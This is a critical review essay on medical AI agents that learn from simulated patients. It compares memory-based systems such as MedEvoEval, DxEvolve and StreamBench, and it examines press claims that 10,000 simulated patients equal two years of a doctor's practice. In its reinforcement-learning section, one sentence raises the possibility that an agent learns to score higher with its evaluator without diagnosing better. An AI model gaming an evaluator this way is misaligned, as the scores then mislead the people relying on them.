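A controlled test avoids both mistakes by running the same model on the same cases twice, once with memory and once without. If $Z_i$ is the result on case $i$, the estimated effect of memory is

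$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Z_i^{\text{on}} - Z_i^{\text{off}}\right)$$

The difficulty of a case affects both terms, so it largely cancels out. The agent should not have seen the test cases during practice. Its memory should stay fixed during the test, so that the result depends on practice alone. Testing the agent with irrelevant memories also helps, since any extra text in the prompt might change its behaviour. Researchers should also retest old cases to check that new experience hasn't displaced earlier abilities.

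### MedEvoEval: shorter consultations, uncertain diagnoses

Zhang made the 500 practice cases and 200 held-out cases from Chinese MedQA questions. Each case has separate parts for what the patient knows, the test results and the marking scheme. At each step, the doctor agent can ask the patient a question, order a test, or finish with a diagnosis, the evidence for it and a treatment plan. It can take up to ten actions and order up to three tests.

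In the memory experiments, Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo played both doctor and patient, and another model, Kimi-K2.5, marked the results. After each case, the system wrote short rules such as "if chest discomfort worsens with exertion, then prioritise an ECG". Before each decision, it retrieved up to three rules and added them to the doctor's prompt.

The outcome score for case $i$ combines marks for diagnosis, evidence and treatment plan, each between 0 and 1:

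$$S_i = 0.5\,S_i^{\text{diag}} + 0.3\,S_i^{\text{evi}} + 0.2\,S_i^{\text{plan}}$$

The utility score then subtracts the cost of the consultation:

$$U_i = 0.6\,S_i - 0.2\,\frac{T_i}{10} - 0.1\,\frac{E_i}{3} - 0.1\,R_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of turns (questions, test requests and failed actions), $E_i$ the number of tests ordered, and $R_i$ the share of those tests that returned no result. Saving one turn is worth 0.02, as much as raising the outcome score by 0.033. This weighting is a matter of judgement, since one more question usually takes little time or effort in a real clinic.

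#### Familiar cases and new ones

Zhang's agent went through the 500 practice cases three times with the memory growing throughout, and once without memory for comparison.

| Run through the same 500 cases | Exact diagnoses | Outcome score | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 46 (9.2%) | 0.246 | 6.13 |
| First run with memory | 68 (13.6%) | 0.261 | 6.32 |
| Second run with memory | 138 (27.6%) | 0.377 | 5.70 |
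| Third run with memory | 171 (34.2%) | 0.430 | 5.38 |

With memory, the agent eventually got 125 more diagnoses exactly right. Only 22 of those came in the first run, when all the cases except some duplicates were new to it. The rest came after the system had marked the same cases and written rules about them. A plot of all three runs would show accuracy more than doubling between 500 and 1,500 "patients treated", even though the agent had met at most 500 different patients.

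The 200 held-out cases show how much of the improvement carries over to new patients:

| Measure | No memory | With memory | Difference (95% interval) | Corrected $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact diagnosis | 26.0% | 29.5% | +3.5 points (−3.5 to +10.5) | 0.711 |
| Outcome score | 0.335 | 0.385 | +0.049 (0.005 to 0.094) | 0.370 |
| Tests ordered | 1.305 | 1.355 | +0.050 (−0.060 to 0.160) | 0.711 |
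| Turns | 6.645 | 5.730 | −0.915 (−1.290 to −0.540) | below 0.001 |
| Utility | 0.019 | 0.068 | +0.0483 (0.019 to 0.078) | 0.017 |

Zhang tested seven measures and corrected the $p$-values because testing more measures makes a false positive more likely. Only turns and utility remained significant after the correction. The gain in exact diagnoses was seven patients out of 200, or 3.5 percentage points, compared with 25 points on the familiar cases. The smaller gain may well be real, but a test would need roughly 1,600 held-out cases to have a good chance of detecting it.

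The formula for utility shows where its gain came from. Fewer turns contributed

$$0.2 \times \frac{0.915}{10} \approx 0.018$$

or 38% of the total. The higher outcome score contributed $0.6 \times 0.049 \approx 0.029$. The slight increase in tests cost 0.002, and the remaining 0.002 must come from fewer tests without a result. So most of the gain in utility rests on an outcome score that did not itself pass the corrected test. The safest reading is that memory shortened consultations by about one turn without visibly harming the diagnosis.

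#### Memory that kept growing

During the held-out test, the system kept writing rules after each case. Each case was new to the agent, but the agent could use rules from up to 199 earlier test cases. If the system wrote rules at the same rate as during practice, about 400 of its final 3,400 rules would have come from the test. The gain therefore includes learning during the test as well as practice before it.

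Zhang also tested the agent with a frozen memory on 100 cases. The agent received relevant rules, the same number of rules that didn't match the case under the same length limit, or no memory. It made 30 exact diagnoses with relevant rules and 25 with mismatched ones, a difference of 5 points (interval −5 to +15). With relevant rules, the outcome score was 0.062 higher (−0.006 to 0.131) and the consultation was 0.7 turns shorter. After correction, the only significant difference between the two kinds of rules was that the agent ordered 0.28 more tests per case with relevant ones. Neither kind made a significant difference on any of nine measures compared with no memory.

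These estimates are about as large as those in the main test, so the continued writing was probably not the main source of the gain. But 100 cases are too few to confirm an effect of this size. Scores also vary between runs with the same memory settings. In two separate experiments on one set of 100 cases, Zhang got outcome scores of 0.263 and 0.276.

The experiment with changed cases had similar results. Over the first 200 cases, before the change, the agent with memory scored 0.230 and the agent without it scored 0.238. The two were almost level during the change (0.348 and 0.345), and the agent with memory was ahead afterwards, 0.277 to 0.242. Zhang treats such small differences as exploratory.

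To check retention, Zhang compared the final memory with earlier snapshots on 450 old cases. The outcome score was 0.009 lower with the final memory (interval −0.034 to 0.017). The comparison did not clearly show forgetting, but the interval includes losses up to about two-thirds as large as the gain on held-out cases.

Changing the model had a much larger effect than adding memory. On 80 practice cases without memory, Qwen-Turbo had an outcome score of 0.304 and made eight exact diagnoses, while GLM-5, a stronger model, scored 0.622 and made 30. A technical repair could also have a larger effect than experience. Qwen3.5 often gave answers in a format the program couldn't use, and software that corrected the format raised its outcome score by 0.122.

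Automatic marking is a possible weak point in all these results, so two physicians marked 80 of the agents' answers without seeing the automatic marks. When they sorted the diagnoses into broadly right and broadly wrong, they agreed with each other on 91% and with the automatic marks on 86% and 90%. This agreement is good enough for comparing groups of cases, but small differences between agents remain uncertain.

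### DxEvolve: a test in a second hospital

In *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent called DxEvolve practised on the records of real patients with acute abdominal pain from a Boston hospital. Each patient had appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis or pancreatitis. The agent starts with the patient's history and must request examinations, laboratory tests and scans. The base model doesn't change.

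After each practice case, the agent sees the correct diagnosis and writes a lesson about which patients it applies to, which tests to order and how to weigh the findings. In one case, a woman had pain on her right side and a history of abdominal surgery. The agent diagnosed a bowel obstruction caused by scar tissue, but she had cholecystitis. The stored lesson names the correct diagnosis and the common mistake, warns against giving earlier surgery too much weight, and recommends an abdominal ultrasound.

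Ren and colleagues kept 400 of the 2,400 Boston patients for testing and let their agent, DxEvolve, practise on the other 2,000. They used four base models: two versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7. On average, the agent's accuracy was 9.1 percentage points higher with stored lessons than without them. Ren and colleagues report $p < 0.001$ for the average gain but no confidence interval. Their abstract gives a gain of 11.2 points because it compares DxEvolve with an older diagnostic program that runs on the same models. Part of that larger gain comes from DxEvolve's better procedure for examining patients, not from accumulated experience.

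#### A curve on fixed test patients

Ren and colleagues also measured accuracy as the number of practice patients grew, always on the same 400 test patients. Like the test curves in the first version of *Agent Hospital*, the resulting curve isn't distorted by early errors or by changes in patient difficulty. Across three base models, the first 1,000 practice patients raised accuracy by 8.97 percentage points and the next 1,000 raised it by 0.9, or about four more correct diagnoses out of 400.

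The curve therefore flattens by around 1,000 patients, an average of 250 per disease. Ren and colleagues report that weaker models stopped improving while stronger ones kept improving slowly. This suggests that the base model affects the maximum accuracy, although a difference of a few patients is weak evidence.

Some of the 9.1 points may come from learning which answers occur in this dataset, since it covers only four diseases. The agent has to name a diagnosis without a list of options. Without lessons, it might suggest any cause of abdominal pain, whereas the lessons repeatedly show it that the correct answer was one of the same four diseases. A simple control would have been to tell the agent without lessons that only four diagnoses were possible.

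#### New patients and new diseases

The best check on this explanation is a test at the Chinese PLA General Hospital. Ren and colleagues took 293 patient records from there and used the lessons from Boston without adding any. The hospital's patients included 243 with three of the four Boston diseases and 50 with diseases that had not occurred in practice. Comparing DxEvolve with and without its lessons, and with the older program, separates the effect of experience from that of the procedure:

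| Test patients | Total gain over older program | Due to procedure | Due to stored lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 400 patients | 11.2 points | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| PLA hospital, practised diseases, 243 patients | 10.2 points | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| PLA hospital, new diseases, 50 patients | 17.1 points | 12.6 | 4.5 |

The total gain is largest for new diseases, but lessons contribute least there. In the second hospital, the benefit of experience was about half what it was in Boston. The benefit that remained is the most encouraging result for accumulated experience in any of these experiments. The table uses English translations of the Chinese records. With the original Chinese text, the lessons added 6.3 points, so the translation probably didn't create the effect.

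The result for new diseases depends on very few patients. Of the 50 patients, 39 had a liver abscess and 11 a urinary tract infection, and Ren and colleagues averaged the accuracy for the two diseases with equal weight. One more correct diagnosis of a urinary tract infection was therefore enough to give each base model the reported gain of 4.5 points. Eleven patients are too few to establish Ren and colleagues' conclusion that the lessons contain general diagnostic skills. The conclusion may still be true, since a reminder to order an ultrasound early could help with many abdominal diseases.

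Ren and colleagues also compared the agent with doctors on the cases of 80 Boston patients. At its best, DxEvolve scored 90.4%, while the doctors had scored 88.8% in an earlier study, a difference of about one patient. The doctors had received the full record at the start, whereas the agent had to request the findings, so the researchers rightly treat the doctors' score as a reference point rather than a direct comparison.

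#### Lessons from mistakes

DxEvolve stores lessons from both correct and incorrect diagnoses. When stored experience turned a wrong answer into a right one, the retrieved lessons came from earlier mistakes more often than usual. Ren and colleagues infer that the agent learns more from mistakes. But patients the agent misdiagnoses without lessons are likely to resemble earlier patients it misdiagnosed, so it would retrieve more lessons from mistakes even if these were no more useful than the others. Repeating the test with each kind of lesson removed in turn would show whether lessons from mistakes help more.

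Ren and colleagues also argue that the lessons improve with practice. Two doctors who didn't know when the agent had written each lesson rated 20 early ones at 4.17 out of 5 on average and 20 late ones at 4.47. The retrieval data support the claim less well. The late lessons, which came from about the last 300 of 2,000 patients (15%), made up 12.4% to 13.5% of all retrievals and 13.9% to 15.9% of those in which lessons corrected a mistake. So the agent used late lessons roughly in proportion to their number, or slightly less.

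### MedAgentSim: five or six extra cases

*MedAgentSim* (Almansoori, Kumar and Cholakkal, 2025) simulates a hospital in which the doctor agent must question the patient and request test results from a third agent. Cases the doctor agent diagnoses correctly go into one store. After a wrong diagnosis, the agent reflects and tries again. If the second diagnosis is correct, the system stores the insight from that reflection; otherwise it discards the case.

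This rule limits what the agent can learn because it discards the cases the agent finds hardest, even though the system has the correct diagnosis for them. DxEvolve instead writes a lesson from such cases.

The paper reports accuracy on 106 MedQA cases as Almansoori and colleagues add one component after another. The percentages convert to these numbers of correct diagnoses:

| Components | Mistral 24B | Llama 3.3 70B |
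|---|---|---|
| Basic system | 48 (45.3%) | 58 (54.7%) |
| With test requests | 50 (47.2%) | 63 (59.4%) |
| With memory as well | 55 (51.9%) | 69 (65.1%) |
| With step-by-step reasoning as well | 56 (52.8%) | 73 (68.9%) |
| With a vote among several agents as well | 57 (53.8%) | 75 (70.8%) |

Memory added five correct diagnoses with Mistral and six with Llama, gains of 4.7 and 5.7 percentage points. Almansoori and colleagues report no confidence intervals. If memory caused no new errors, a paired test gives $p = 0.0625$ for Mistral and $p = 0.031$ for Llama. If the Llama agent instead corrected seven diagnoses and made one new error, for the same net gain of six, its $p$ would rise to 0.07. Similar gains with two models are somewhat more convincing than a gain with one, but the experiments are not independent because both models answered the same cases.

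The order in which Almansoori and colleagues added memory and the instruction to think step by step may also matter. Retrieved cases contain worked consultations, which could help the model reason in much the same way as the instruction does. If they had added the instruction first, the gain attributed to memory might have been smaller.

The paper's largest gain is on 288 cases from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database that also supplied DxEvolve's patients. The full system with Llama reaches 79.5% on these cases, compared with 36.8% for the basic system. But the full system includes every component in the table, so we can't tell from this 43-point gain how much the stored cases contribute. MedAgentSim also has no separate practice set. Its memory grows as the agent works through the cases it is scored on, so the score includes early cases handled when the memory was nearly empty.

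### StreamBench: large gains on recurring diseases

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these tests in *StreamBench*, which measures how agents improve at several kinds of task when they receive feedback after each answer. In its medical task, the agent chooses among 49 diagnoses for each of 1,764 patients from DDXPlus, a set of computer-generated patient profiles. The feedback indicates only whether the agent's answer was right.

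The most successful method for a single agent stores a case only if the answer was correct, then retrieves 16 similar cases for each new patient. It works much like the case library in Agent Hospital, without a rule base. Wu and colleagues compared it with a model that received no examples and with one that received 16 fixed examples with correct answers:

| Base model | No examples | 16 fixed examples | Growing memory |
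|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku | 52.85% | 60.98% | 70.56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58.90% | 73.58% | 86.34% |
| GPT-4o | 70.64% | 83.45% | 92.01% |

GPT-4o gained 21.4 points with a growing memory. Sampling error on 1,764 patients is one or two points for each score, so chance could not plausibly explain the gain. Wu and colleagues also retested the three older models with the patients in five different orders, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed.

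The fixed examples, a control containing no experience from the stream, raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 12.8 points. They probably helped partly by showing the model what kind of answer the task requires. Accumulated experience accounts for the other 8.6 points, or 9.6 on average with the three older models. So 16 worked examples are enough to produce about half of the apparent effect of treating patients.

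These accuracies are cumulative, so the agent's accuracy at the end of the stream was probably higher. Each patient was new to the agent when it answered, but there was no separate held-out test.

The starting score for GPT-4o also looks low. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) reports a diagnostic accuracy of 91.55% on DDXPlus (interval 89.1% to 94.0%) for GPT-4o, one of several standard models it compares. That is about the same as GPT-4o's accuracy in StreamBench with a growing memory. The two evaluations present the patients differently and may mark the answers differently, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, the 21-point gap between the two starting scores is as large as the gain from memory.

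#### Right answers, wrong answers and other agents' cases

Wu and colleagues found that storing wrong answers could lower accuracy below that of an agent with no memory, even when the prompt labeled them as wrong. Lessons from mistakes did help in DxEvolve, probably because its feedback is more informative. In StreamBench, the feedback may rule out influenza but leave 48 other diagnoses to choose from. DxEvolve receives the correct diagnosis and can record what it overlooked. Feedback in a clinic is often closer to StreamBench's, since a doctor may learn that a treatment failed without finding out what the patient had.

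As in Agent Hospital, storing only correct answers leaves the memory with few cases of the diseases that the agent often misdiagnoses. Wu and colleagues addressed this by having GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku take turns with the patients and share one memory. Accuracy rose to 83.50%, compared with an average of 70.56% when each model had its own memory. For example, GPT-3.5 had trouble diagnosing chronic sinus infections, but Claude could recognise them, and GPT-3.5 could then use Claude's correct answers.

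The combined agents treated no more patients than a single agent did. Their 13-point advantage came from a better collection of cases, so two agents that have treated the same number of patients can have very different amounts of useful experience.

### Agents that change the model itself

Reinforcement learning offers another way to learn from simulated patients. The agent conducts a consultation, an evaluator gives it a reward, and training changes the model's parameters so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In its simplest form, one training step is

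$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_1, \dots, a_T)$$

where $a_1, \dots, a_T$ are the agent's questions and decisions, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to them, $r$ is the reward and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Unlike in MedAgent-Zero, the experience ends up in $\theta$ itself.

Zhu and colleagues' DoctorAgent-RL trains a doctor agent by having it practise asking questions with a patient agent, while a separate evaluator rates the consultation on several aspects. This training could change how the agent chooses questions in general, whereas a case retrieved from memory may suggest a good question for one kind of patient. What the agent can use also no longer depends on how many cases fit into a prompt.

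There is reason to expect a different curve, but readers could also misread it in new ways. Training can use the same patient many times, so 20,000 consultations may involve far fewer than 20,000 patients. The agent may learn to score higher with the evaluator without getting better at diagnosis. It may also lose other skills, and deleting a bad rule won't restore them, so a retention test matters more than for an agent with a separate memory. Zhu and colleagues add that skills learned in simulation may not carry over to real clinics.

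It is an open question whether such an agent keeps improving for longer. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, which studied agents outside medicine, also found diminishing returns. A fair comparison in medicine would take one base model, train one copy by reinforcement learning, give another copy a memory, and test both on the same unseen patients. MedEvoEval, DxEvolve, MedAgentSim and StreamBench all keep the model fixed, so none of them can provide this comparison. Zhang has made the experiment easier by publishing 3,103 recorded consultations and 3,386 single decisions in a form suitable for training. Recordings of the held-out cases would have to be removed before training.

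The patient agent can also change, as it does in EvoPatient. *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution* (2024) presents this system mainly as a source of practice patients for human medical students. As the patient agent learns to give more relevant answers, the doctor agent's task may become easier, which alone could raise its score. A test of the doctor agent would need to use the same version of the patient agent before and after practice.

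### The gains compared

Memory helped most where the same diseases kept returning. StreamBench averages 36 patients for each of its 49 diagnoses, and DxEvolve had about 500 practice patients per disease. MedEvoEval draws its cases from exam questions about all of medicine, so a new patient will often have a disease that the agent has rarely or never seen. This difference in repetition probably explains much of the difference in gains, although the base models, feedback and kinds of patient also differ.

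| System | Test cases | What changed | Gain in diagnostic accuracy on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedEvoEval | 200 held-out | Memory from 500 practice cases, still growing during the test | +3.5 points (−3.5 to +10.5) |
| DxEvolve, Boston | 400 held-out | Lessons from 2,000 practice patients | +9.1 points ($p < 0.001$, no interval) |
| DxEvolve, PLA hospital, practised diseases | 243 | The same kind of lessons from Boston | +5.0 points (no interval) |
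| DxEvolve, PLA hospital, new diseases | 50 | The same kind of lessons from Boston | +4.5 points (no interval) |
| MedAgentSim | 106, no separate practice set | Memory added to a system with test requests | +4.7 points with Mistral, +5.7 with Llama (no interval) |
| StreamBench, GPT-4o | 1,764 in a stream | Growing memory instead of 16 fixed examples | +8.6 points (no interval) |
| StreamBench, GPT-4o | 1,764 in a stream | Growing memory instead of no examples | +21.4 points (no interval) |

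## Where the "years of practice" come from

The comparison with years of medical practice comes from one division. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues assume that a human doctor treats around 100 patients a week. Ten thousand simulated patients are then worth 100 weeks of work. That is slightly less than two calendar years, but a doctor who works 48 weeks a year would need 25 months, and the paper duly puts the time at "over two years". As a formula,

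$$Y = \frac{N}{r\,w}$$

where $N$ is the number of simulated patients, $r$ the number of patients a doctor treats in a week and $w$ the number of working weeks in a year.

The number of patients in the claim varies. The conclusion of the same paper mentions "tens of thousands" of patients but still gives the human equivalent as at least two years. At 100 a week, 20,000 patients would take more than four years, and no agent in the first version practised on more than 10,000. The third version's "several years" fits its runs better, since 20,000 patients come to 4.2 years and 50,000 to 10.4. But that version also states that a doctor agent can treat many more patients than a human doctor does in a lifetime. A doctor who kept up the assumed rate for 35 years would treat 168,000, over three times as many as in the longest published run, though the simulation could run for longer.

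The agent scored 93.06% on respiratory exam questions using rules from 8,000 patients, or 80 weeks of practice at 100 patients a week. The group's own institute, Tsinghua AIR, rounded this up in *AIR Creates a Virtual Hospital, Enabling AI Doctors to Self-Evolve* (2024), which attributes the score to "nearly 10,000" patients and approximately two years. With GPT-4, adding those rules to the agent's reading produced one more correct answer out of 72 than the reading alone.

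The other half of the claim, "a few days", depends on computing speed. Li and colleagues list how fast the language model generates text among the limits on their hospital. If OpenAI's servers had been ten times faster, the agent would have gained its two years of practice in hours, with the same patients, stores and accuracy.

### Is 100 patients a week realistic?

A rate of 100 patients a week means 20 a day, or 24 minutes each if the doctor does nothing else in a 40-hour week, which is believable for a general outpatient clinic. But a psychiatrist who gives every patient an hour can see at most 40 a week, while a doctor who spends five minutes on each could see 100 in little more than a day. Agent Hospital has departments for both psychiatry and respiratory medicine, so a single rate can hardly suit both.

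Rates also differ between countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, estimates that doctors in Korea, Japan and Türkiye have the most consultations per year. An earlier edition of its report found the lowest numbers in Sweden and Norway. The estimates are derived from consultations per inhabitant and leave out research, paperwork and the care of hospital inpatients. The OECD warns against using them to measure productivity because consultations vary in length and effectiveness. So even official statistics don't provide a standard number of patients per year of practice. A sound conversion from patients to years would need weekly patient counts for each specialty and country.

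Without such counts, the best one can do is to see how much the answer depends on the assumption. With 48 working weeks a year, the same simulated patients convert into very different lengths of time:

| Patients per week | 8,000 patients (exam score) | 10,000 patients (first version) | 50,000 patients (longest run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.7 years | 8.3 years | 41.7 years |
| 50 | 3.3 years | 4.2 years | 20.8 years |
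| 100 | 1.7 years | 2.1 years | 10.4 years |
| 200 | 0.8 years | 1.0 years | 5.2 years |

The assumed 100 patients a week is not extreme, and a lower figure would give the agent more years of practice. The larger problem is that the formula uses only the numbers of patients and weeks. It leaves out what happens during a visit, how varied the patients are, and how much the agent improves. An agent that treated the same patient 10,000 times, or learned nothing from 10,000 different patients, would also be credited with two years of practice.

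### What one simulated patient consists of

In the first version, a doctor agent "treats" a patient by answering three multiple-choice questions. A visit to a clinic involves a good deal more:

| | One patient in the first version | One clinic visit |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | A written list, complete from the start | Whatever the patient mentions, the doctor asks about and an examination reveals |
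| Tests | One choice from 16, with several correct answers | Any number of tests or none, each with a cost and a delay |
| Diagnosis | One of eight respiratory diseases | Any disease, several at once or none |
| Treatment | One of three plans, for a mild, moderate or severe case | A plan that suits the patient's other illnesses, medicines and wishes |
| Correct answer | Immediately, for every question | Often late or uncertain, and sometimes never |
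| Next patient | A new one | Perhaps the same one, with the illness further along |

There are only 384 possible combinations of answers ($16 \times 8 \times 3$). For the patient with the two-week dry cough, the agent chooses a blood test, chronic bronchitis and the mild plan. A human doctor would probably also ask whether this patient smokes, has had a fever or takes an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood-pressure drug that can cause a dry cough, but the test format doesn't allow the agent to ask such questions.

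A fairer conversion would use the time a person would need for the work the agent did. The agent answered three multiple-choice questions for each of 10,000 patients, or 30,000 in total. At one minute per question, which is also an assumption, a person would finish them in 500 hours, or twelve and a half 40-hour weeks. So about three months of the "two years" correspond to work the agent did. The rest is time human doctors spend talking to patients, examining them, explaining things and writing notes, none of which the agent had to do.

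In some ways, the agent gets better practice than a human doctor. Many of a doctor's visits are for a repeat prescription or a sick note and offer little practice in diagnosis. The agent also receives the correct answer for all 10,000 patients, which no doctor does. For learning only to tell these eight diseases apart, a simulated patient with an answer key may well be better practice than an average clinic visit. Which is better depends on the skill being learned, so the number of patients alone isn't enough to compare them.

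### The same "years", different gains

Liu and colleagues' OpenHospital can be compared directly with the first version of Li and colleagues' Agent Hospital because it used only slightly more practice patients. At the same rate, OpenHospital's roughly 10,800 cases come to 108 weeks, or 2.25 years. The table also applies this rate to other runs, including DxEvolve, the agent that practised on real records of patients with abdominal pain.

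| Practice | Patients | "Years" at 100 a week | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Hospital, first version | 10,000 | 2.1 | From below 40% to 95.6% at best |
| OpenHospital, all agents together | 10,800 | 2.25 | From 48.1% to 57.3% |
| Agent Hospital, third version, per department | Up to 20,000 | Up to 4.2 | From 77.0% to 95.3% on average |
| DxEvolve, first 1,000 patients | 1,000 | 0.2 | Up 9.0 points |
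| DxEvolve, next 1,000 patients | 1,000 | 0.2 | Up 0.9 points |

About two years of "practice" raised accuracy by more than 55 points in one simulation and by nine in another. The tasks differ too much for this to show that one learning method is better, and for the same reason "years" is misleading as a common unit. The gain per year also changes within a single run. At the assumed rate, Agent Hospital's cardiology agent made most of its progress in the first five months of a run lasting four years and two months.

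The figure for OpenHospital also depends on whether one counts the doctor agents' experience together or individually. The 38 agents shared the cases, so if they split them evenly, each treated about 284 patients, which is less than three weeks of work.

Patients in different simulations are also not equivalent. An OpenHospital patient requires an exchange of questions and answers, test orders and sometimes advice from a colleague, but counts for as much in the conversion as three multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues recorded that their language models read 16.04 million tokens for an early batch of about 500 patients and 14.83 million for the final batch, or about 32,000 tokens per patient at first and 30,000 later. The consultations themselves were much shorter, because these totals include the patient agents' reading, the evaluation, and presumably many rereadings of the same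 conversation.

### From the paper to the press

The claim reached newspapers within weeks. Global Times' *China's first AI hospital town debuts* (2024) reported that AI doctors could treat 10,000 patients in a few days, which would take human doctors at least two years. Ang's *'Self-evolving' virtual hospital concept in China to go public in 2025* quoted the sentence about tens of thousands of patients but didn't mention that the larger number should have meant more years. The Beijing city government's website later carried a more modest version, Beijing Daily's *This Hospital in Beijing to Introduce AI Doctors Next Year* (2024), which said that AI doctors gained experience with "thousands of patients" in a few days.

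DailyAI's *China Unveils World's First AI Hospital* (2025) makes the larger claim that AI doctors can do in one day what would take human doctors three years. It puts the hospital's capacity at 3,000 patients a day. A doctor who sees 100 patients a week would need 30 weeks to see 3,000, and would see 14,400 in three years. In this account, the hospital also has 14 AI doctors. If they share the patients equally, each one treats 214 a day, which is about two weeks of work for a human doctor. Independent on Saturday's *Forget the stethoscope* (2025) is vaguer, and puts the time human doctors would need for 10,000 patients at "months or even years".

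Some articles also combined the number of patients with the exam score. MedTech World writes that the AI doctors "can treat 10,000 patients with 93% accuracy in a matter of days". The 93% is the share of 72 exam questions that the agent answered correctly, and the exam did not involve treating patients. On simulated patients, the first version's best result for choosing a treatment was 77.6%. The Nurse.org article, *AI Agent Doctors Score 93% in Diagnostics at China's Virtual Hospital* (2025), explains that the hospital has no human patients, but its headline presents the exam score as a diagnostic score.

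#### A simulation described as a hospital

An early 2026 article on the Hungarian news site Origo would have led readers to believe that a hospital in Beijing had replaced its doctors. It describes Agent Hospital as a working system in which 14 AI doctors and four AI nurses do the work instead of humans and can care for 3,000 patients a day. It then repeats the comparison of a few days with two years. The article says that the technology has left "virtual space" only when it turns to a real hospital in Beijing.

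In March 2026, the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua announced the world's first fully autonomous AI hospital. The article mentions virtual cases and, further down, says that the project is still a simulation and that clinical use would require more trials and a safety assessment. It also reports a warning from Zhang Wenhong, a Chinese specialist in infectious diseases, that AI can make mistakes an experienced doctor would easily notice. But it gives the 93.06% as a score on MedQA without saying that the questions covered only respiratory diseases.

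The researchers have made more careful claims than many of these articles. In the first version, Li and colleagues concede that "there may be still some discrepancies to real-world records". In the third, they write that doctor agents "seem to acquire medical expertise" from practice. Liu Yang, who leads the project, told Global Times that AI in medicine would need strict compliance with regulations, thorough validation and ways for humans and AI to work together. He stressed in China Daily's *AI-powered hospitals to offer faster, expanded care* that the agents are not designed to replace doctors.

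But the researchers and their university encouraged the idea of compressed time. The third version of the paper calls Agent Hospital a "time accelerator", and Tsinghua University describes a virtual world that "accelerates the evolution of AI doctors". China Daily wrote of a "time-compression engine" that simulates every stage of care far faster than real time. In the published learning method, the agent answers questions about illnesses, but a reader can easily take these phrases to mean that it has followed many illnesses from start to finish.

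Getting the system to real patients was slower. In May 2024, Liu expected it to be in operation in the second half of that year. He later told Ang that it would go public in the first half of 2025, and in May 2025 China Daily reported an expected launch "later this year". Delays are common in medical software, and these may have had nothing to do with how well the agents performed. The simulation can't speed up regulation or the collection of evidence from actual patients.

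#### Tairex in 2026

Liu's team founded Tairex to bring Agent Hospital to market. In an April press release, Tairex (2026) described the product as a "virtual medical world" with AI doctors for more than 1,000 types of disease, and made no comparison with human years. At a launch event on 21 October, the company presented a larger system, with 54 AI doctors, several million AI patients and over 10,000 diseases. Two Chinese journalists, Xiaohua Ma (2026) in *医生决策、AI当“分身团队”，能否破局医疗资源不均* and Aiping Ma (2026) in *多智能体协同生态系统将构建医生分身智能体*, both reported that the AI doctors can complete over 10,000 consultations a day in the virtual world and score over 96% on MedQA.

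At the old rate of 100 patients a week, 10,000 consultations a day would amount to about two years of practice. But neither article makes clear whether one AI doctor handles them all. If the 54 AI doctors share them, each conducts about 185 a day, again some two weeks' work for a human. The exam score is weak evidence of the value of these consultations, since the best base models reach about 96% without any simulated patients. Xiaohua Ma's article compares the exam score with the familiar 87% for human experts.

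In the same article, a medical expert complains that most approved AI products have fixed abilities when they leave the factory and don't get better by "seeing more patients". The claim is appealing because Tairex offers a system that does get better this way. After the simulated practice, the company's design has a second stage in which the agents work alongside doctors in real hospitals. Its chief product officer, Qiao Yuchen, said that doctors make the final decisions on diagnosis, treatment and medication.

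### Human years in games and robotics

AI researchers were converting simulated practice into human time well before Agent Hospital. In 2018, OpenAI reported that OpenAI Five, its program for the team video game Dota 2, played about 180 years of games against itself every day. Counting each of its five characters separately gave 900 years, so there too the total depended on whose experience was included. By the time the program beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, it had played for about 45,000 years.

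A year has a clear meaning in this case, the amount of play that would take a year at the game's normal speed. Apart from some restrictions on the rules, the program practised in the same game in which it later played the champions. It learned slowly, needing 45,000 years of play, thousands of times as much as any human professional has had. People accepted that it was good at Dota because it beat the best players. In Agent Hospital, Li and colleagues present the years as evidence of efficiency. They write that agent evolution is "more efficient than human", which is true of the time it takes but doesn't follow for the number of patients.

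OpenAI's work on a robotic hand is a closer parallel to a simulated hospital. The hand learned to turn a block in its fingers from about a hundred years of simulated practice, completed in 50 hours. Simulated physics only approximates real physics, just as a generated patient only approximates a real one. OpenAI therefore kept varying details of the simulation, such as the friction and the size of the block, so that the program wouldn't depend on those the simulation got wrong. When OpenAI tested the program on a physical hand, a version that had practised without these variations did far worse. The number of simulated years therefore doesn't show by itself how well a program will work outside the simulation.

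### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Li and colleagues have a better argument for simulated practice than the number of years. In the third version of their paper, they divide a doctor's training into two phases, some 20 years of school, college and medical school followed by three years of residency. They argue that language models have been trained on the textbooks but have had no equivalent of residency. A simulated hospital could provide it, and if the skills carry over to real medicine, the result might be "superhuman AI doctors", as AlphaGo Zero was superhuman at Go.

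AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can surpass its makers without human examples. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won all 100 games against the earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. In Agent Hospital, too, practice is fast and no human has to grade the attempts.

Agent Hospital also has a clever way to judge diagnoses, because it starts with a disease and writes a patient who has it. Writing a plausible patient with shingles is easier than recognising shingles in an unknown patient. A language model may therefore be able to set diagnostic problems that it couldn't reliably solve, and a doctor agent that practises on them could become better at diagnosis than its base model. The gains on held-out simulated patients fit this idea. Li and colleagues say that the comparison with years of practice holds only if skills from the virtual world work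 in the real one, and they used the exam questions to test this.

But these verdicts are less reliable than the result of a game of Go, because the answer key depends on a language model's account of each disease. If real patients differ from that account, further practice makes the agent better at the wrong task. The exam offers some protection against this, but the simulated patients' measurable contribution to the exam score was small.

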